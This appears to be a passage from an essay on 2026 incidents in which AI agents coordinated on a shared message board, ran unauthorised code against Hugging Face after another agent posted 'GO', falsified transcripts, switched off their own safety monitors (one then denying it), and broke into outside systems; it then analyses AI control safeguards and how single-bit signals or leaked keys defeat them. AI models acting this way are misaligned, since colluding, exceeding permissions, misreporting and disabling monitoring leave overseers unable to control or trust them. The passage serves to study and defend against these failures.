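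METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Nobody had told them to create a channel, so there is now evidence that agents will sometimes build one unprompted. OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of training in which it had allowed other agents to communicate.

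One of the most consequential messages was among the shortest. An agent had stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that this was unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission and ran the code. The permission could have been sent as a single bit, because it only had to answer a yes-or-no question.

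OpenAI had monitors that read its models' chains of thought, but it was not running them on these tests. It later ran its current monitors on the transcripts and found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. People had also missed earlier signs. One team noticed activity on an earlier message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not know about it.

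Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, though only on a small scale. The researchers also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, because there was far too much for three people to read.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The company running the tests told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfigured network left them connected. Each run involved a single agent, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with others or to hide anything. It believes the incidents would not have happened if the network had been isolated as intended.

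This case shows that stored records are of little use until someone searches them properly. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some relevant transcripts, and the company did not find a January incident until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In a later test, one of its new chain-of-thought monitors missed the worst incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems under attack as simulated.

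Agents can also interfere with the monitoring. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while doing their tasks and that one of them had then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system, and another removed its monitor while copying code from a different project (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, and it had seen several other cases in which agents started software with the monitoring switched off.

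None of these accounts describes agents communicating through heat, sound, radio or processor timing, and there appears to be no confirmed public case. Investigators mostly studied transcripts and network activity, which would not record such a signal directly. But they also read many of the agents' chains of thought, where they might have found a plan to send one. The most likely explanation for the lack of cases is that agents had easier ways to communicate. If companies block those, these accounts will be less useful for predicting what agents do next.

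### Safeguards that work without a complete record

AI control is the design of safeguards meant to hold even if an AI model is working against its operators. Some safeguards for teams of agents depend on seeing or blocking every message. These include rules that two agents must not communicate and any arrangement that treats two agents' judgements as independent. For example, when one agent must approve another's work, a single unseen bit can signal to the reviewer what to let through.

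Limits on agents' actions apply whatever messages the agents send each other. If each of ten agents may spend $100 a day without a person's approval, the ten can lose at most $1,000 a day, however they coordinate. In Alhindi's example of a malicious email to an accounts department, the company could allow payments only to bank accounts that an employee has already approved. It would then matter much less which agents passed the hidden instruction along.

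The 2026 incidents give this approach some support. Anthropic found that the filters it uses in its products to block dangerous actions would have stopped two of the three incidents it studied in depth. Its cyberattack filters, which it had switched off for the tests, as is usual in such work, would have stopped all three. However, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

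Agents can pool their permissions by sharing login details, which are short enough to send through almost any channel. They did this in the Hugging Face attack. An operator therefore has to set limits for the group as a whole. It can also issue credentials that work only from one agent's machine, so that other agents can't use a leaked copy.

Putting agents on separate hardware removes channels that would otherwise need monitoring, but the agents also need separate services. OpenAI's agents ran in separate virtual computers, and a shared software service was enough to connect them. OpenAI has since added more isolation, meant to stop an agent that breaks into one service from using it to reach the internet or the company's other networks.

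Using different models makes matching choices less likely. Suppose that two reviewers each miss a harmful change with probability q, and that r is the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 for independent reviewers to 1 for identical ones. Both miss it with probability

q² + r q(1 − q)

If q is 10%, this is 1% for independent reviewers, 5.5% if r is one half, and 10% if r is 1, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. The results from Aharon and colleagues suggest that r is lower for models from different families, but r is unlikely to be zero because mixed groups also found focal points. Different models can also send each other messages, and a reviewer from any company adds nothing if it follows another agent's signal.

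Independent checks of results avoid this problem if the checker can't take part in a plot. A simple program can rerun a calculation or test code on a separate machine, and a person can compare a delivery with the order. Lampson's customers did something similar when they worked out their own bills. The check has to use the result itself, because the agents' account of their work may be false. It also works only for results that somebody can verify, and many tasks that companies give to agents, such as strategic advice, have no quick test.

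An agent that finishes its task correctly may also have leaked a password along the way, and checking its work would not reveal the leak. The operator can shorten the time τ during which a leaked password or key is useful. At 1 bit per second, an agent would need just over four minutes to leak a 256-bit key, and software can make the key expire before then. A medical diagnosis doesn't expire, so the only sure protection is to keep it from agents that don't need it.
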